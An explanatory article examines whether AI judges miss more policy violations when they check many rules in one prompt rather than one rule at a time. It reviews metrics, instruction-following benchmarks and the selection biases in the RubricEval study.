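# Does checking many policies at once make AI judges miss violations?

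## What it means to check many rules in one prompt

An AI judge is a language model that reads a text and decides whether it meets stated rules. Companies use such judges to screen comments, inspect customer-service replies and grade the output of other models. A judge usually has several rules to check. A moderation policy can run to dozens of clauses, and a rubric, the list of criteria for grading a text, may have ten items. The operator can put the whole list into one prompt or send each rule separately. The evidence conflicts on whether using one prompt makes the judge miss more violations. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, found that accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points with one prompt, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found almost no difference between the two methods.

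Suppose a shop's reply to a customer whose coat arrived torn must follow ten company rules. It must greet the customer by name, apologize, state the refund amount, include a return label and end with the case number. It must not promise a date for the refund, blame the courier, mention internal codes, offer a discount or run past 120 words. The reply follows nine of these rules but tells the customer the money will arrive by Friday.

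The shop can have an AI judge check this reply in three ways. It can send all ten rules in one call and ask whether the reply complies, which gives a *single overall verdict*. It can send the same rules in one call but ask for a separate verdict on each, which is *bundled checking*. Or it can make ten calls, each with the reply and one rule, which is *per-rule checking*. This costs more because the judge has to read the reply ten times. The single overall verdict gives the least information. A judge that answers "does not comply" may have caught the promised date, or it may have objected to an acceptable apology and missed the date.

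Real systems use all of these. The judge prompt in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) tells the model to act as a quality inspector, lists several dimensions of company policy (workflow, wording, privacy and so on) and asks for one score from 1 to 5. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a compliance judge receives a whole rulebook and looks for violations in several candidate replies. For example, it should flag a reply that tells an invited friend the size of the inviter's bonus, because the friend shouldn't be given that information even if it is accurate. In contrast, the default prompt of *Autorubric* (2026), the open-source framework in which Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges, gives the model a single criterion to evaluate independently.

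The literature has no settled names for these set-ups. Pan and colleagues call bundled checking "checklist-level" and per-rule checking "rubric-level", because they use "rubric" to mean a single item. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, call them "batched" and "independent".

The bigger problem is that studies make different comparisons. Pan and colleagues compared checking rules together with checking each rule separately. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) compared one prompt containing four of Google's content policies, 40 clauses in total, with a separate prompt for each policy. Every prompt produced a single yes or no. Accuracy was between 2.2 and 13.7 points lower with the combined prompt, depending on the policy and the model. But the single-policy prompts also covered several clauses with one verdict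 (the misinformation policy has eight). The result is therefore evidence about whether a longer rulebook makes a single yes-or-no answer less accurate. A company that already gets ten separate verdicts from one call cannot use it to estimate how much accuracy it loses.

### The measures

Suppose the shop tests its judge on five replies and four of the ten rules, and people have already determined which rules each reply breaks. In the table, a *hit* is a violation the judge flagged, and a *miss* is one it didn't flag. A *pass* is a rule the reply followed and the judge didn't flag, and a *false alarm* is a rule the reply followed but the judge flagged.

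| Reply | No promised date | States refund amount | No blame on courier | Gives case number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B | miss | false alarm | pass | pass |
| C | hit | pass | pass | pass |
| D | pass | pass | false alarm | hit |
| E | pass | hit | pass | pass |

*Recall* is the share of real violations that the judge flags. The judge flags three of the four violations, so recall is 75% and it misses 25%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant cases that the judge wrongly flags. It flags 2 of 16, or 12.5%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on violated rules (75%) and on satisfied rules (87.5%), or about 81%. *Exact-match accuracy* is the share of texts on which every verdict is right. Three of the five replies (A, C and E) qualify, so it is 60%.

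Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 17 out of 20, or 85%. A judge that approved everything would still score 80% while missing every violation. The same problem occurs in real evaluations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested automatic evaluators on customer-service agents and compared their policy verdicts with human labels. Weighted agreement ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that calling every case compliant would have scored.

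Plain accuracy can also favor the wrong judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges checking 1,000 cases, 83 of them violations. One judge misses 20 violations and the other misses 36. The judge with more misses has the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raises fewer false alarms on the 917 compliant cases. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, giving 81% to the judge with fewer misses and 75% to the other.

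Balanced accuracy is therefore the better summary, but it can stay the same even when a judge misses more violations. A judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of 90%. A judge with 80% recall and no false alarms has the same balanced accuracy but misses twice as many violations. If bundling turned the first judge into the second, a study that reported only balanced accuracy would find no effect.

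Changes to a judge's prompt move the two kinds of error in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues had judges give the verdict before the written critique instead of after it, the judges recognized more of the satisfied criteria and fewer of the unsatisfied ones. This order still had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. (Zhang and colleagues count a satisfied criterion as the positive case, so their "true negative rate" is what we call recall here.) A judge can also be far too strict. The policy judge in *PROBE* (2026), checked against human labels on 207 cases, missed only 4 of 42 violations but flagged 121 of 165 compliant cases.

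### Why exact-match accuracy falls with every added rule

Exact-match accuracy drops as a list grows even if no rule disturbs another. Say the judge is right on each rule 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets *n* rules all right is then 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

0.95^*n*

The chance that every verdict is right is 77% for five rules, about 60% for ten and about 36% for twenty, even though the judge is as accurate on each rule as before. *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) calls this measure subset accuracy and describes it as very strict, because a nearly right set of verdicts counts the same as a wholly wrong one.

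The formula assumes that errors on different rules are independent, which may not be true. With ten rules at 95% accuracy each, exact-match accuracy could be as high as 95% if all the errors occurred in the same few difficult texts, or as low as 50% if no text had more than one error. A small drop in accuracy per rule also produces a larger drop in exact-match accuracy. If bundling lowered accuracy per rule from 95% to 93%, exact-match accuracy over ten rules would fall from 60% to 48%, assuming independence.

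*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) separates the arithmetic from the real loss in a neighboring problem, where models must *follow* up to ten instructions while writing and a program checks the result. The paper predicts the rate of complete success by multiplying the success rates of the single instructions. For ten instructions, the prediction was off by 0.34 on average when those rates were measured one instruction at a time, but by only 0.02 when they were measured with the other nine present. The multiplication therefore held up well, but the rates that went into it had changed once the instructions shared a prompt. The same check would work for judges, but it needs the accuracy for each rule, both alone and alongside the others, which studies that report only exact-match accuracy don't provide.

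### Possible causes of a real loss

If a judge does get worse on each rule when it checks them all in one call, several hypotheses could explain why. The evidence for most of them comes from tasks that only resemble rule checking.

The judge may skip a rule. Pan and colleagues suggest this, along with "cognitive load" and interference between items, as a likely explanation for their result, not as a finding. If the judge gives only a single overall verdict, the output doesn't show that a rule was skipped. In bundled checking, the judge still has to write something for each rule, so it would probably mark a skipped rule "satisfied" without examining it. If so, skipping should lead to more misses but no more false alarms.

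One verdict may influence the next, similar to what psychologists call the halo effect. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence and then consistency in one output. The two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. This is suggestive at most, because a model that could not tell the two qualities apart would show the same correlation in separate calls. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran a better-controlled test. They inserted a random low score into the prompt, presented as an earlier judge's, and seven of eight models lowered their own scores. On company data with human labels, an earlier wrong label turned about 10% of correct verdicts into that wrong label. But the earlier verdict concerned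 the same question about the same text, so these results don't show whether a verdict on the apology would sway a verdict on the refund date.

A rule's place in the list may matter too. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and rotated the order of the criteria. The position of a criterion significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. These were quality ratings, though, and a shift of that kind would not necessarily change a verdict on whether a rule was broken. In *Supporting Human Raters*, the election misinformation policy lost the most accuracy. It came last in the prompt, and the paper attributes the loss to that position. But the test never varied the order, and that policy also started with the highest accuracy, so it had the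 most room to fall.

Adding rules also makes the prompt longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did worse on math, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could retrieve everything relevant. The effect varies by model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded its questions with irrelevant text to separate the effect of length from that of the number of options, and found that length was a secondary factor for some models, including the Gemini series. How much the added length could matter depends on how long the judged text is. Half of the comments in *Supporting Human Raters* had eleven words or fewer, so the policies made up nearly the whole prompt. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues,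 2026), the coding-agent records given to the judges average 49,400 tokens (word fragments), so ten one-line rules would barely lengthen the prompt.

Finally, the judge may reason less about each rule. Pan and colleagues found that judges did better when they wrote a rationale before the verdict, whether they checked rules together or one at a time. If a bundled call has a fixed output limit, the judge has to divide that reasoning among all the rules. Some bundled prompts don't allow it at all. For example, Xu and colleagues told the model not to explain its scores when it judged several criteria at once, but asked for detailed feedback when it judged only one.

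In *Supporting Human Raters*, the judge produced exactly one token, yes or no, whether the prompt held one policy or four. It wrote no reasoning and had no earlier verdict that could influence its answer, so neither mechanism can explain the loss in that test. Skipping, position, length and the change in the question itself remain possible causes.

Stureborg and colleagues point out that scoring several qualities together could in principle help, because the score on one may inform the score on another. A judge given the discount and refund rules together might be less likely to confuse them.

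### The experiment that would isolate the effect

A clean test would change only the number of rules in the prompt. It would use texts that people have labeled for every rule. The same judge would check the same rule, in the same words, on the same text, once alone and again with one, four, nine and nineteen other rules. The other rules and the order of all the rules would be random, so that the effect of a rule's position isn't mistaken for the effect of the number of rules. Harada and colleagues built their benchmark for models that write text this way, keeping the task fixed and changing only the number of instructions.

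Ten separate calls with 500 reasoning tokens each total 5,000 tokens, so a bundled call limited to 500 gives each rule a tenth as much. The main comparison should therefore keep the allowance per rule the same. A second comparison, with the total fixed, would show how much of any loss a larger allowance could recover. A further test could present one rule plus irrelevant text as long as the other nineteen rules in a twenty-rule prompt, to measure the effect of length alone.

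The results should show misses and false alarms separately for each number of rules. They should also include a measure of noise, since a judge can give different answers to identical calls. Rao and Callison-Burch resent a tenth of their bundled requests to measure this noise, and they kept the criterion texts identical in both modes. Peng and colleagues have 2,458 human labels and report that batching is more efficient but less accurate, though their main measure, balanced accuracy, combines misses and false alarms.

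Such a test also needs enough violations, because recall is measured only on them. In the example from Collot and colleagues, 1,000 cases yield only 83 violations, and a recall of 76% on 83 cases has a standard error of nearly five points. A real five-point loss could easily go undetected in a set that small unless the analysis compares the two modes on each violation.

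## What happens when a model must follow many instructions at once

Several benchmarks test how well a model follows rules while writing, with anywhere from one to several hundred rules in the prompt. They don't test whether the model can check a finished text against those rules. The rules are mostly ones a program can check, such as "include this word", so the scores don't depend on an AI judge. How far the results apply to judges depends on why models fail to follow the rules when writing.

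### Hundreds of keywords in one report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called IFScale. The model writes a business report, and each instruction tells it to include one exact word. The words come from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a text search checks whether each one appears in the report. The number of instructions rises from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, with five random draws of words at each step.

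The paper covers 20 models from seven providers. With ten keywords, every model included at least 92% of them. With 500, the best model included 69% and the worst 7%. The table gives the shares for six of the models.

| Model | 10 | 100 | 250 | 500 | Shape of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 85% | 69% | threshold |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 98% | 63% | threshold |
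| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 95% | 73% | 53% | linear |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95% | 74% | 49% | linear |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 43% | 17% | 9% | exponential |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27% | 9% | 7% | exponential |

In *threshold decay*, accuracy stays almost perfect up to some number of instructions, then drops more steeply and varies more from run to run. OpenAI's o3, the clearest case, lost two points between 10 and 250 keywords and another 35 between 250 and 500. In *linear decay*, accuracy falls steadily throughout. In *exponential decay*, it drops sharply at first and levels off at 7% to 15%. The two models with the clearest thresholds are both reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

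The shape of the decline matters to anyone who tests a prompt on a short list and then extends it. A linear decline gives some warning, but testing o3 with 100 keywords would not have shown how accurate it would be with 500.

The scores leave out some failures because Jaroslawicz and colleagues sent the prompt again when a model refused, only listed the words or wrote an incoherent report.

### Up to ten instructions of different kinds

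Harada and colleagues used far fewer instructions but made them more varied. Their writing benchmark, ManyIFEval, combines 216 tasks (a blog post about sleep, for example) with 15 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum length, a number of bullet points or a ban on commas. Each task appears with one to ten instructions that don't conflict. The table shows five of the ten models they tested, and its last column raises the accuracy per instruction to the tenth power.

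| Model | Accuracy on one instruction alone | Accuracy per instruction among ten | All ten followed | Predicted by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column is a simple version of the multiplication that Harada and colleagues use to predict complete success. Their formula assumes independent successes and takes the rates measured with all *n* instructions in the prompt (*p*₁ for the first, *p*₂ for the second and so on):

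P(all *n* followed) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

When given ten instructions, GPT-4o followed 85% of them on average. If it had an independent 85% chance of following each one, it would follow all ten with probability 0.85^10, or about 0.20. The measured rate was 0.21.

GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone. If it had kept that rate with ten at once, it would have followed all ten in 54% of texts (0.94^10). The share was about 20% because its rate per instruction also fell by nine points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate per instruction fell by only two points, so most of its drop in complete success, from 95% to 48%, would have happened even if that rate had stayed the same.

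The rate at which these models follow every instruction falls gradually from the second instruction onward, with no threshold. A regression that uses only the number of instructions predicts this rate to within about ten points, even for combinations it was not fitted on.

An average score can mask a large drop on one instruction. Harada and colleagues also built a coding benchmark with up to six style rules, one of which limits lines to 79 characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed this rule 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 20% of the time when given all six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 97% to 2%. GPT-4o, however, averaged 93% on single rules and 94% with all six. Another rule required an MIT License notice, a standard block of legal text. A model that pasted the notice in long lines would break the line limit even if it had only those two rules to follow, so the drops may come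 from a conflict between the two rules rather than from the number of rules.

### Whether newer models hold out longer

Newer models are much better at including many keywords at once. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, reran IFScale in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models performed roughly as they had before. The newer models included all 500 keywords, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop keywords at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000, while GPT-5.5 still included 99%.

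The improvement is much less impressive when the instructions are harder. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve instructions of 36 kinds. Some only required the model to include a certain word, while others called for sentences that grow steadily longer or a sentence that correctly states its own word count. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but it followed only 80% of the instructions overall. Seven was the lowest number of instructions at which it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three instructions or fewer.

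GPT-5.5 handled 5,000 keywords almost perfectly but failed one in five of Vasileva's instructions, even though no prompt contained more than twelve. The kind of instruction mattered far more in these tests than the number, so a claim that a model "can follow 2,000 instructions" is hard to interpret without knowing what the instructions were.

Averaged over all the models, accuracy on a single instruction was 72%, and each further instruction multiplied it by 0.922. With eight instructions, accuracy on each one was about 41%, and 5.7% of texts followed all eight. For a model with 41% accuracy, Harada and colleagues' formula would put the share of texts following all eight below 0.1%. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent within each model, so the gap probably comes from averaging the models together. A few strong models produce most of the fully compliant texts, so the formula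 has to use each model's own rates instead of the average.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The share of essays that followed every rule was as follows:

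| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

The fall is larger than it would be if rules failed independently. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of its essays when there were ten, which under independence would mean that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, about 60% of its essays would still have followed all 80 rules, but none did. The mix of rules also became easier as the list grew, because Eliav added only word rules, which were easier than the five fixed rules. However, the essay stayed short while the number of words it had to contain rose.

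Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (bulleted markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and placed them in either the system prompt, which holds an application's standing instructions, or the user's message. No format was consistently best. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7. Gemini Flash also did much worse with 40 or more rules when they were written as prose or a table. Its answers often contained only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules, with no essay.

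In all of these benchmarks, the instructions govern a single text. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, points out that each new instruction therefore leaves fewer texts that satisfy all of them. The text gets harder to write as the list grows, and the results can't separate that difficulty from the effect of having more instructions to follow. *Instruction Capacity* avoids this by using a task in which following one instruction never interferes with following another. The model receives a meaningless string of nouns and a list of replacements, such as "lake" to "stone", and must copy out the string with every replacement made.

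In Kutomanov's experiment, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the string needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Accuracy therefore declined with the number of rules, even though the rules did not compete, and it also depended on how often the model had to apply them. Kutomanov tested only this small, older model, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer ones can handle more rules.

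*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the long prompts of real AI agents, also reports that models generally do worse with longer instructions and more constraints. But it uses the number of constraints already in each prompt instead of varying it, so prompts with more constraints may differ in other ways too.

### Position in the list, and how instructions fail

Jaroslawicz and colleagues split each keyword list into thirds and divided the error rate in the last third by the rate in the first. With few keywords, position made almost no difference. The bias toward early keywords peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords. Beyond 300, most ratios settled between 1.0 and 1.5, as models began to miss keywords throughout the list. Some ratios are based on few errors: at 250 keywords, o3 missed late ones 2.3 times as often as early ones, but it missed only five or six per report.

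Vasileva shuffled the order of up to twelve instructions and found almost no correlation between position and success (0.029 on average). This fits the IFScale result for short lists. Other experiments with short lists did find that position mattered, but the favored positions differed. *Deconstructing instruction-following* tested five models with up to 20 constraints and reports that they followed constraints more successfully at some positions near the start and near the end. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Li and colleagues with up to 20 required words, in which GPT-4 favored words early in the list and Llama 3 8B favored late ones. Putting the most important rule first may therefore help with one model and hurt with another.

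The type of instruction largely determines whether a model omits it or carries it out wrongly. IFScale counts an error as a modification if the model used a variant of the keyword ("accountable" for "accountability") and as an omission if the word was missing. As the lists grew, omissions came to make up most of the errors. At 500 keywords, GPT-4.1 made about five omissions for every modification, and Llama 4 Scout made 35. But a model has few ways to get a keyword wrong other than leaving it out.

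Models often narrowly missed Vasileva's harder instructions, as a 48-word text would miss a 50-word requirement. As the list of instructions grew, compliance fell most for those the model had to keep track of throughout the text, such as never using the same word twice. It fell much less for those the model could satisfy with a single decision, such as including a given word.

Newer models also fail in ways that affect the whole answer. In Arize's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through and wrote that the report was impractical. When given more than 5,000 keywords, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

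### From following rules to checking them

Vasileva used programs to score the texts, partly in the belief that an AI judge would struggle with the same long lists. That is plausible, but the benchmarks don't establish it, because they test writing, which has difficulties that judging lacks.

In the shop example, the writer of the reply must fit a greeting, an apology, a refund amount, a return label and a case number into 120 words, so each item leaves less space for the others. Part of the decline in the benchmarks comes from this competition for space, which a judge doesn't face. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. A judge that has found the case number can still count the words, and it can return to the same reply for every verdict.

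Kutomanov's replacement task and an experiment by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov describes both suggest that competition isn't the only cause of errors. In Wang and Sun's experiment, the model reads a stream of updates to named items and must then give the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two items but less than 5% right with 46, and accuracy also fell as items were added when the total input length stayed the same. This task is closer to asking a judge several independent questions in one call, because the answers don't constrain one another. But the stream was full of outdated values meant to cause confusion, which a list of company rules usually doesn't contain.

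Omission may also be a problem in judging, though a smaller one. A business report has no set place for each keyword, so a model can leave one out without creating a visible gap. A judge checking several rules at once must give a verdict on each, which may prompt it to go back to each rule. This doesn't prevent every mistake, because in Kutomanov's task each replacement also has a fixed place in the answer, and GPT-4o mini still made mistakes as the list grew.

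The distance between the rules and the verdicts could also matter. In Kutomanov's task, accuracy dropped as the model got further into its answer. Once the decline began, each doubling of the distance from the start cut the odds of a correct replacement by a factor of about 14. Kutomanov suggests that the growing distance from the rule list may be responsible, but did not test this. A judge that writes a paragraph of reasoning on each of twenty rules also moves further from the list with every verdict. If distance is the cause, repeating each rule just before its verdict should help. In a related study that Kutomanov cites, Epstein and colleagues scattered requirements through a long conversation and found that repeating them all at the end raised the share that models followed by 22 points.

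The effect of rule order on judges is hard to predict from writing benchmarks. With ten or twenty rules, a typical length for a rubric, those benchmarks suggest small effects whose direction depends on the model. But Xu and colleagues found significant shifts in judges' scores with only four to six criteria, so models may be more sensitive to order when they judge than when they write.

We also shouldn't expect the same rules to be hard for a writer and a judge. A writer can obey "do not offer a discount" by not mentioning one, and bans on particular words were among the instructions that held up best in Vasileva's tests. A judge has to search the whole reply to check that no sentence offers a discount, however it is worded. The rule about the case number is easier for the judge, which can stop as soon as it finds the number.

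Vasileva had three models check and revise their own texts in another pass. The share of fully compliant texts rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude Opus 4.7. This is weak evidence that checking a list of instructions is hard too, because if checking were much easier than following, a model should be able to repair its own work. But the models may have found violations that they couldn't fix without causing others.

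Harada and colleagues tested a judge more directly in ManyIFEval by having GPT-4o judge texts that their program had already scored. With five instructions, the program found 57% of the texts fully compliant and GPT-4o found 82%. With ten, the figures were 21% and 66%. The judge's overestimate grew from 24 points to 44, so the judge appears to get worse as the list of instructions gets longer.

But the longer list also produced many more failing texts. Even if GPT-4o passed every compliant text, it must have passed at least 57% of the failing ones with five instructions and at least 56% with ten, so by that measure it was about equally poor at both lengths. There is still a hint that it did worse with ten. The program's scores match those for GPT-4o's own writing, and if these are the same texts, a failing text broke about 1.3 instructions on average with five in the prompt and 1.9 with ten.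 The judge therefore had more violations to notice in each failing text with ten instructions, but may have caught no larger a share of those texts.

This comparison doesn't show how checking many instructions at once affects a judge's accuracy. Harada and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o received all the instructions in one call, and they compared it with a program rather than with GPT-4o checking one instruction at a time. Pan and colleagues later tested the same judge both ways.

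## RubricEval's test of whole checklists against single items

RubricEval, which Pan and colleagues released in March 2026, tests whether AI judges can tell if a response meets a particular rule, such as writing every sentence in the future tense or adopting the persona of a very shy eleven-year-old girl. Pan and colleagues took 4,273 instructions from six instruction-following benchmarks, together with 20,685 rules that people had written or checked. Nine models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the responses. The benchmark contains 3,486 judgments, 2,034 in an Easy subset and 1,452 in a Hard one. Each consists of an instruction, a response, one rule and the verdict Pan and colleagues treat as correct.

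To compare bundled with per-rule checking, they ran Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 on a sample from both subsets. Each judge worked both ways, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The scores are balanced accuracy, on which random guessing gets 50%. (In this table and the later ones, the differences come from the unrounded figures.)

| Judge | Written reasoning | Per-rule checking | Bundled checking | Difference in points |
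|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 69.0% | 61.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 77.4% | 69.9% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 75.5% | 63.4% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 82.2% | 70.4% | 11.7 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points in both modes, so the difference between them stayed almost the same. This counts against the idea that bundled checking does worse because the judge has to spread its reasoning over many rules. Bundled checking lowered accuracy about as much when the judges wrote no reasoning, and neither model reasons privately before it answers.

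Asking Qwen for reasoning could improve its accuracy about as much as splitting the checklist. It was 69.9% accurate when it judged the whole list in one call with reasoning, and 69.0% accurate when it judged each item separately without reasoning. With GPT-4.1, splitting the list helped more than asking for reasoning.

The choice of judge can matter more than either. Pan and colleagues also tested four judges on the benchmark's different kinds of rule. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% for GPT-4o to 86% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On rules about the order of elements in a response, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 95%.

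### The loss depends on the type of instruction

RubricEval has four types of instruction. *Constrained* instructions set several requirements for a single answer. *Compositional* ones link their requirements logically, for example by making one apply only under some condition. *Multi-turn* instructions build up over a conversation, and *system* instructions come from the standing prompt that sets a model's role or limits. With written reasoning, the balanced accuracy for each type was as follows:

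| Type | Qwen, per-rule | Qwen, bundled | GPT-4.1, per-rule | GPT-4.1, bundled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 74.2% | 66.7% | 82.9% | 69.6% |
| Compositional | 83.2% | 77.1% | 80.8% | 74.6% |
| Multi-turn | 76.8% | 60.9% | 83.5% | 57.9% |
| System | 75.3% | 74.9% | 81.5% | 79.7% |

With reasoning, judging the whole checklist at once instead of item by item lowered accuracy on multi-turn instructions by 16 points for Qwen and 26 for GPT-4.1, but by less than two points for either judge on system instructions. Without reasoning, the losses on system instructions were 6 and 10 points, so reasoning nearly eliminated the loss there. On multi-turn conversations, reasoning raised GPT-4.1's whole-checklist accuracy only from 56% to 58%.

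The length of the list doesn't explain this pattern. Across RubricEval's sources, the average number of rules per instruction ranges from 2.5 in SysBench to 9.8 in AdvancedIF, the two sources of system instructions. Weighted by the number of judgments each source contributes, the average list has about eight rules for system instructions, six for constrained, five for multi-turn and four for compositional ones. If the number of rules were the main cause of the loss, the loss should have been largest for system instructions, but it was smallest for them.

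This is only a rough check, because the types differ in more than the length of their lists. In a conversation, for example, a judge must work out which turn each rule refers to, and it may confuse the turns more easily when checking several rules at once. Pan and colleagues also used each instruction's existing list, so their results can't show how much accuracy falls with each added rule. They didn't test their own explanation, "cognitive load", either.

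### How the benchmark selected its judgments

RubricEval includes a judgment only if four judges (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) disagreed about it while reading the whole checklist. This is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but it makes the benchmark poorly suited to comparing whole-checklist and single-item checking. When yes-or-no verdicts disagree, at least one must be wrong, so every judgment in the benchmark is one that at least one judge got wrong while reading the whole checklist.

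The filter also removes evidence in favor of bundled checking. Suppose the four judges read the shop's reply about the torn coat with all ten rules in the prompt, and all four notice the promised refund date. That rule then drops out of the benchmark, so the results can't show whether any of the judges would have missed the date when given the rule alone.

Pan and colleagues then had judges check the remaining rules one at a time. When the judges all agreed, their verdict became the label and the judgment went into the Easy subset. Reasoning models acting as "meta-judges" decided the other cases, and Pan and colleagues discarded any on which the meta-judges disagreed.

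A made-up example shows how much these two steps could distort the comparison. Four judges each make the same 1,000 judgments, with independent errors, and are right 90% of the time both when reading whole checklists and when checking each rule alone, so bundling does no harm. They would still disagree on about 344 judgments when reading whole checklists, and they would all agree on about 226 of those when checking each rule alone.

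| Judgments | Number | Bundled verdicts that match the label | Per-rule verdicts that match the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Judges disagreed in bundled checking | 344 | 71% | 90% |
| Judges also agreed in per-rule checking (Easy) | 226 | 71% | 100% |

The first two rows assume correct labels. Per-rule checking appears to be 19 points better after the first step and 29 points better after the second, although the judges are equally good both ways.

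These figures come from the same verdicts that were used for the selection. If the judges ran again and their errors were pure chance, both modes would return to 90% and the apparent advantage would disappear. The bias would persist in a new run only if judges tend to repeat their bundled-mode mistakes, which they probably do. Rao and Callison-Burch found near parity between the modes on nine test sets, but they also found that switching modes changed more verdicts than repeating the same request did. Each mode therefore seems to have some recurring errors of its own.

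Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a similar problem with language models answering test questions. They removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using one model's internal representations, then tested 18 models on the rest. The filtered tests were generally harder for all the models. On one test of logical inference, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Filtering hurt the results of the model used in the filter most. Each model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom.

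By analogy, RubricEval should be hard for judges whether they check items one at a time or all together, but unfairly hard when they check them together. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring the difficulty of such a test with the models used to build it, and GPT-4.1 was one of the models used to build RubricEval. They also found that filtering with stronger models left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so RubricEval may also contain too many contested cases.

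Selecting contentious cases would matter even if every label were correct and every error recurred. Suppose bundling lowers accuracy by ten points on the fifth of judgments that are contentious and has no effect on the rest. Accuracy would fall by two points over the whole workload, but by ten on a benchmark made only of contentious cases. A company that checks mostly clear-cut rules could therefore see a much smaller drop than RubricEval suggests.

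### How the labels could favor per-rule checking

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the test they are studying helps determine the diagnosis they score it against. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this incorporation bias and explain that it makes the test look more accurate than it is. Their example is a study of how well scans detect faulty shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if surgeons decided to replace it, but the surgeons had looked at the same scans before deciding.

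RubricEval used GPT-4.1 as one of the judges whose verdicts set the Easy labels, and GPT-4.1's per-rule verdicts at that stage match every Easy label by construction. When GPT-4.1 checked the rules one at a time again for the comparison, with reasoning, it scored 95.7%. That score partly measures how consistently GPT-4.1 repeats its earlier verdicts.

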